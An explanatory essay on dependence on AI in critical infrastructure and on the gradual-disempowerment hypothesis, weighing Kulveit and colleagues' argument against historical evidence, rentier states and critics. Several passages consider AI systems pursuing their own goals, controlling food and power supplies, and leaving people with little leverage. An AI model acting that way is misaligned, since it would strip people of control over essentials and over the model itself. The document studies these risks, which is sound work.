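In the model, the first year goes comparatively well because farmers can still drive their tractors while they prepare to work without fuel. That year could be much worse in a fully automated economy. If the tractors had no driver's seat and relied on software in a distant data centre, farmers couldn't use them when that software was unavailable, even with full fuel tanks.

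*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to feed people after nuclear winter or the collapse of infrastructure. One low-technology option is to extract protein from leaves, which a community could do without a working grid. Such methods would help most if people had practised them and made the equipment beforehand.

### When AI makes the decisions

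People depended on electricity and software long before modern AI. An ordinary pump controller might start filling a water tower when it is 60% full and stop at 90%. If the controller breaks, an engineer can watch the gauge and follow the same rule. An AI might instead choose when to pump by predicting the weather, demand and tomorrow's electricity prices. If it failed, the water company could return to the old rule and pay a bit more for electricity.

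That fallback gets weaker if the company redesigns its system around the AI. With better forecasts, the company might decide that a 12-hour reserve of water is enough and sell the land under its second tower. The old rule would still work on an ordinary day, but engineers would have half as long to deal with a breakdown.

AI already helps grid operators forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Water companies use it to find leaks and schedule pumps, and retailers use it to predict sales and plan deliveries. On farms, it can tell weeds from crops or steer machinery. In most of these jobs it gives advice or works within limits set by people and simpler controls, so current failures are weak evidence of what would happen if AI ran entire supply chains.

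A bad decision can also be harder to notice than an outage. Suppose an AI learned from ten years of data how much treatment chemical to add to river water, and then a wildfire changed what the river carried. The AI might add too little for weeks without setting off an alarm. Engineers would have to test the water independently of the AI to discover the mistake.

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in the systems that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* names as risks the gradual drift of models and the bypassing of safety processes. It emphasises clear human oversight and encourages operators to check whether they need AI and to continuously monitor any AI they use.

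Rules for fallbacks come closer to requiring that people be able to live without AI. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify to prepare operators for attacks during an international conflict. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, the agency wants operators to plan to run safely for weeks to months while cut off from other networks. They should assume that the internet, phones and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to their control systems. CISA also wants them to back up important files and practise replacing equipment or working manually.

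In July, CISA and its partners published the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to disconnecting vital control systems from all other networks. Under the guide, operators first identify those systems and their most important customers, then sort their networks by how critical and trustworthy each one is, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026).

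A waterworks that followed this advice couldn't rely on an AI in someone else's data centre. It would need an AI on its own computers, a simpler controller or staff who could do the job. Many operators are probably far from ready. A security company executive quoted by longform.social says most can't list the outside companies they depend on, though his company has a commercial interest in the problem.

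The guidance is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), calls it an emerging expectation and mentions insurance disputes and litigation. An operator that ignored it might therefore find it harder to defend that decision after a failure.

### What a fallback costs

To illustrate what a water company might pay to prepare for a long failure, suppose it serves 500,000 people and earns $100 million a year.

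| Measure | Cost per year | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Hand wheels and local controls | $0.3 million | Staff can run the works without the central software |
| Two surprise drills | $0.2 million | The company finds out whether they really can |
| Twelve extra operators | $1.2 million | People can cover manual shifts day and night |
| Another day of stored water | $3.0 million | Staff have 24 more hours to restore the supply |
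| A second supplier of control software | $0.5 million | A bad update stops only part of the system |

The total is $5.2 million, or about $10 per customer. The measures work best together, since extra operators can do little without hand wheels. Drills are cheap and probably the best place to start, since they show which other measures the company lacks.

Suppose these measures would prevent a four-day failure that otherwise happens once every 25 years. If the failure costs each resident $500 in lost work, illness and bottled water, the total is $250 million, or an average of $10 million a year. That is almost twice what the fallback costs.

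The company would gain much less. It might lose $1 million in sales and pay $10 million in compensation, which averages $0.44 million a year. Even if its managers fully understand the risk, it has no financial reason to spend $5.2 million, because most of the harm falls on residents and the company doesn't pay for it.

Competition makes the problem worse. A food distributor that keeps 2% of its sales as profit would lose half of that profit if a fallback cost 1% of sales. If it raised its prices instead, it would lose customers to cheaper distributors without a fallback. It also couldn't rely on borrowing lorries or planners from other companies in an emergency if they all used the same AI and had also decided against paying for a fallback.

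Some customers pay for reliability. A hospital may choose a supplier with its own generators, and a bank may keep copies of its data in two regions. These buyers know what a failure would cost them and can require protection in their contracts. A household can store some water and tinned food, but it can't pay for a second team to run the waterworks.

Regulators can require every company to have a fallback, so that none loses customers to competitors that avoid the expense. They can also make companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause, although a company that would go bankrupt anyway has less reason to worry about the full bill. Fallbacks also need testing. According to Digital Substation, the recommendations after the Iberian blackout included mandatory tests of whether power stations can start without outside electricity. These tests would take place every three years or after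 major changes to a station's control or protection systems.

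## Political power when firms and states no longer need workers

A regulator will make a water company keep a fallback only if the government cares whether people have water. Governments have practical reasons to care, because the people who drink the water also work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines did all of that, people would have to rely on votes, laws and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

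### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
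2. AI removes that need.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them.
4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.
5. People may therefore lose their influence for good.

The claim about need draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes and soldiers. Governments also need people to cooperate. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and no tax office could cope if it had to force most people to pay. Even a totalitarian ruler has to recruit secret police from the population and can't treat their families too badly. Automated police would have no families and, if they worked as designed, would never refuse an order. Kulveit told CBS News that states which stop needing their citizens are less likely to be democratic.

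Competition from machines could weaken a state's financial incentive to educate children. Suppose educating a child costs the state $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000. With taxes at 30%, the state gets $150,000 back, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the child has a reason to pay for her schooling. If competition from machines cuts that gain to $50,000, the state gets back only $15,000 and loses $85,000. It would then pay only if someone in power wanted the child educated for her own sake, or if her parents could cause trouble for the government.

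Kulveit and colleagues see a similar safeguard in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, or at least lost ground to others. If AI systems could spread such an ideology, it could survive without healthy human followers, or without any human followers.

They also doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes, and firms that profit from automation could do the same. Remedies can also backfire. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, since each firm, ministry and voter may have a good reason to hand one more task to machines.

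### Miners, soldiers and taxpayers

Strikes are the clearest case of people getting their way because others need their work. When British coal miners cut production in the winter of 1973–74, the government put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity, called an election and lost power. The miners got a large pay rise. Ten years later they went on strike for almost a year and lost. This time the power stations had big stocks of coal and burned more oil, and some miners kept working, so the electricity stayed on. The country still used a lot of coal, but it could go longer without the strikers' work.

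Taxes have also given people political leverage. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, living on customs duties and old royal rights. He recalled it in 1640 because a war with Scotland cost more than he could raise without its consent. But paying taxes doesn't give leverage to people who can't refuse to pay. Black Americans in the South paid taxes for generations while their states kept most of them from voting.

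Military service has also helped people win the vote, but the link is loose. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, including many who had fought in the war without it. Women over 30 also got the vote if they met a property qualification, but most of the women who had worked in munitions factories were younger and had to wait until 1928. In the United States, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote, and the voting age fell to 18 in 1971. When the draft ended two years later, 18-year-olds kept the vote.

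A state that needs people may also prefer to control them. Kulveit and colleagues present mass education as a response to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions serve people well even now. Its main political evidence is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions in the United States. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers later found in the same data that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that the rich won only slightly more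 often when the two groups disagreed. American voters therefore probably have more influence than the essay suggests, but less than textbook accounts of democracy suggest.

History supports a weaker claim than Kulveit and colleagues make. People win rights more easily when they can withhold something others need, and those rights can outlast the need. It is harder to say how long rights would last if the state needed people for nothing, because that has never happened. When American 18-year-olds no longer had to fight, for example, the state still needed their work and taxes.

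### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a state no longer needs workers. Their governments live on income from something like oil instead of taxing their people's work. In *Politics of the resource curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross cites a narrower definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the income directly to the state and only a few people help to produce it. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center gives the usual explanation of the political effect, which is that people have less reason to demand that a government account for itself when it doesn't need to tax them.

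In a 2001 study of 113 countries, Ross found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and region. Their governments taxed little, spent freely and put more money into security forces. Their people were less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that seem to help people organise. In his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, Ross dated the pattern to around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. By the time he wrote it, oil states were 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

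Victor Menaldo attributes the problems blamed on oil to institutions that formed before anyone found it, according to the University of Washington's *Book by political scientist Victor Menaldo debunks notion of resource curse* (2016). He and Stephen Haber had earlier followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil income didn't generally make them less democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resources helped make them rich, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

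There is fairly good evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and found its first big oil field in 1969. Its government saves much of the oil money in a national fund and spends it under rules that parliament sets. Norway shows that a democracy can handle oil wealth, which is some comfort. But it doesn't show how a democracy would fare if its people were no longer needed as workers, because Norwegians still work and taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of what their government does.

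Oman, a Gulf monarchy, provided for its people without giving them much power. Under Sultan Qaboos, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, but its infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand in 1971 to 109 in 2010. These figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they face. Qaboos came to power during a communist-backed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over.

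Suppose a ruler who cares only about staying in power has 10 million subjects. Paying each of them $2,000 a year costs $20 billion, while a police force large enough to control an angry population costs $25 billion, so he will pay his subjects. If automated police can do the same job for $5 billion, he will buy the police instead. Oman's example is therefore less reassuring than it looks for a world with automated police, even though most of the money there did not come from anyone's labour.

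Qatar poses a different problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Foreigners make up more than nine in ten of its workers and do most of its essential work, yet they can't vote and the state can send them home. Qatari citizens live very well, although the country depends much less on their work. Legal status matters more there than usefulness, partly because an employer can replace any one foreign worker with another.

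### "The Intelligence Curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on the comparison with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. Once AI does the work, governments and companies would earn money from machines and would have no financial reason to invest in people.

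They argue that human teachers could lose their jobs even though parents may well want to keep them, because the state would have no incentive to fund the schools. Companies that sell to ordinary people would decline as their customers ran out of money, while landlords and energy companies would do better than ever. A country that taxed AI firms to pay for a basic income might also fall behind countries that let the firms reinvest.

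Drago and Laine expect the curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could replace those people too. Another difference favours people in countries without oil-like wealth today. An oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own population, but if every country automated, there would be no foreign workers earning wages to buy its exports. The owners of the machines would have to use the output themselves or trade with one another.

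Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money for warning signs. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to resemble those of Norway or Saudi Arabia. But Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world. A better indicator would also consider whether voters can still decide how to spend the money.

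The essays argue convincingly that if taxes on work disappear, states will no longer profit from educating people. But they are too quick to dismiss elections as a reason for states to look after people. Losing those taxes would not automatically end elections, and politicians who want to win them would still have to offer voters something.

### Pensioners and voters

Rich countries already support many millions of people who don't work. Pensioners do especially well, since governments are often afraid to cut their payments. One reply is that workers have reasons to support pensioners, because almost all workers expect to grow old and many have retired parents. Children, who don't work either, will do so later. A fully automated economy would have no workers to support the people who depend on these payments.

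People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test, because many never work and nobody expects them to. Democracies still pay for their care, so economic usefulness can't be the only reason states support people. Their care takes only a small part of the budget, though, and their relatives work and vote. If nobody worked, public support would cost far more, but the people living on it would also be most of the electorate, so they wouldn't need to persuade a majority of taxpayers to be generous.

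A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He points to Mitt Romney, who complained during the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. They could still vote, and Romney lost. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work matters more.

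Unemployment also affects elections. Imas told Patel that, according to the political scientist Andy Hall, a two-point rise in unemployment is enough to change the political climate completely. If AI put large numbers of people out of work while elections still functioned, politicians would presumably face pressure from voters.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects politicians to hear about job losses but be unable to do much. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he predicted that candidates would promise to protect jobs, then find no workable way to do so because of competition with other countries. He also fears that when 30% or 40% of people have nothing but free time, they could block roads every day, and governments would restrict protest to keep the country running. Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would lose political power as a result of having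 so much capacity to make trouble.

Duvenaud adds that a basic income would set people against one another, because a bigger payment for one group would mean a smaller one for another. As he admits, this assumes a fixed total, and people could also campaign together to increase it. In a fast-growing economy, a government might find it easier to raise everyone's payment than to fight the public, at least until repression became cheap.

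A more basic weakness of the vote is that someone has to enforce the result. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whom officials, judges and soldiers obey. If machines did those jobs, it would depend on whose instructions the machines followed. A constitution could require them to obey the courts, but someone would still have to control their code and check that they complied.

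### An advocate for everyone

AI might also give citizens more political power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Alignment Forum, suggests that many oversight problems could go away if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Someone who can't read a 2,000-page tax bill could have her AI work out what it would cost her, draft an objection and find others to sign it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates of this kind.

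Duvenaud doubts that a government would let people have AI good enough to organise an effective protest or a coup. He expects the state to keep the most capable models for itself. His point is strongest for secret work such as planning a revolt. An AI advocate a year behind the government's might still understand a bill perfectly well. But even an excellent advocate can only argue, and somebody in power needs a reason to listen.

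Another objection in the notes is that the argument doesn't explain how *everyone* would lose power, since someone would still lead the government and someone would still run the AI companies. Carl Shulman argued against Critch that leaders with honest AI advice would see the danger coming. According to the notes, only a few dozen leaders, in the United States, China and a handful of companies, would have to agree to prevent it. A guess in the notes is that universal disempowerment despite reliable AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

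Duvenaud answers with historical examples. English landowners had the land and the connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The notes sketch another route, in which about twenty companies compete to sell AI that flatters people and plays down the risks, and the people who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. This could happen, but many more things would have to go wrong than for power to become concentrated. Everyone outside the few dozen leaders would lose their political influence either way, so for them the difference is small.

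### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out conflict. In their account, every feedback makes the problem worse and people hardly resist. But workers have organised against new technologies before. Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than textile workers were. Countries would also react differently from one another, so Jedlička doubts that a single smooth, worldwide decline is the most likely future.

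Jedlička seems right about the smoothness, but it is less clear that conflict would help people keep their influence. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Those soldiers were people, who could at least have refused their orders. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, so his argument gives more reason to think the future is hard to predict than to think it is safer. Differences between countries are more encouraging, because a country that kept people in charge could show others how, provided its rivals didn't overwhelm it.

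According to the notes on the Alignment Forum, a coup gives people a few days to react, while a gradual loss of power would give them years to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. Mowshowitz replies that some early steps can't be undone. For example, a government can't recall a powerful model after its developer has published it for anyone to copy.

The claim that people would lose their influence permanently is the weakest part of the argument. As with dependence, Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate explanation of why people would have no realistic way to recover it. Sahoo (2026) offers one explanation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to judge those decisions, and eventually they can't contest them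 at all. But people can slowly relearn skills, and nothing in Sahoo's account stops them from trying.

A stronger explanation of how a regime could become permanent is that its army and police would never change sides. Dictatorships often fall because soldiers defect, officials stop cooperating or the economy collapses. Kulveit and colleagues note that even very cruel systems have been limited by their need for people. Suppose a regime normally has a 5% chance of falling each year, which gives it about even odds of lasting 14 years. If automation cut that chance to 0.5%, it would have about even odds of lasting 138 years. That would be terrible for several generations, but the regime would be permanent only if the chance kept falling towards zero, and nobody has shown that it would.

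### Power over those supplied

People who can no longer strike lose their leverage over others. If they also depend on others for food, electricity or money and have no substitute, whoever can cut off the supply can make demands of them. The miners of 1974 had this kind of leverage over British industry. In an automated economy, the owners or controllers of the machines would have it over everyone else.

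In Pullman, a company town near Chicago, the same firm paid the wages and collected the rents. It cut wages sharply in the depression of 1893 but did not lower the rents. The workers went on strike, and other railway workers supported them by refusing to handle Pullman cars, until federal troops helped break the strike. Tenants who had never worked for the company or for a railway could have done much less to resist.

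| Who controls supply | What might hold it back | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Elections, courts, officials who refuse orders, rival states | Vote it out while elections still work |
| A few firms | Competitors and the state | Change supplier, or vote for a government that will break up or take over the firms |
| AI systems acting for themselves | Other AI systems, and any controls that people kept | Very little without a fallback |

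A state is most likely to hold this position first, because it would probably be paying the people who had lost their wages. Imas calls it a dangerous sharing of power when people depend on an elected official for basic needs, and therefore prefers shares to government cheques. Shares would help protect people from a government that wanted to cut a payment in the budget, but would offer less protection from one ready to ignore the courts.

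Having only a few firms would be less dangerous if people could switch between them. If a town has three food companies and any two can feed it, no single company can starve it. But if all three ran on the same AI model, the company that made the model would have power over all of them. It might also have power over the state if the army and the tax office used the model, and then voting for a tougher government wouldn't be enough to restrain it.

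AI systems that pursued their own goals would be the hardest to bargain with, since they wouldn't need people's votes, money or work. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought Drago and Laine had overlooked this possibility. He doubted that AI could do every job in the economy while a handful of owners stayed safely in charge. Trammell thinks people could also lose political power to AI without a revolt. He told Patel that human judges, jurors and lawmakers may be temporary, because countries with more efficient AI-run governments would tend to outcompete the rest.

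The state seems the least bad of the three, because people already have ways to remove a government and have used them many times. Those ways work best before the government controls both people's income and an automated police force.

### What voters did in 2026

Democrats won both houses of the United States Congress by wide margins in November 2026, after candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, power bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters were weighing many other issues too, so the result doesn't show what they wanted done about AI. Any AI bill the new Congress passes will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

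People have a more direct say in local politics, especially over data centres, but local decisions control only part of the outcome. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents packed its meetings. The developer continued the project outside the city, and state regulators approved its electricity supply that December.

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Ohio's rule on reserved power and the technology companies' promise to pay their own way are meant to protect households from higher bills. But in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. None of these protections slows the replacement of workers much. They show that voters can get protection from particular harms, which is easier than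 deciding how far automation should go.

Evidence from 2026 can't test the main argument, because governments still need people. American unemployment is low, workers earn roughly 50% to 60% of national income, depending on the measure, and soldiers and police are human. Both Kulveit and colleagues and their critics would expect voters to have influence under these conditions.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that voters will have lost most of their influence by 2060. She would have put the chance of a normal, competitive election in 2026 at 95% if voters were going to lose that influence, and at 99% if they weren't. After seeing such an election, she should lower her estimate to about 49%.
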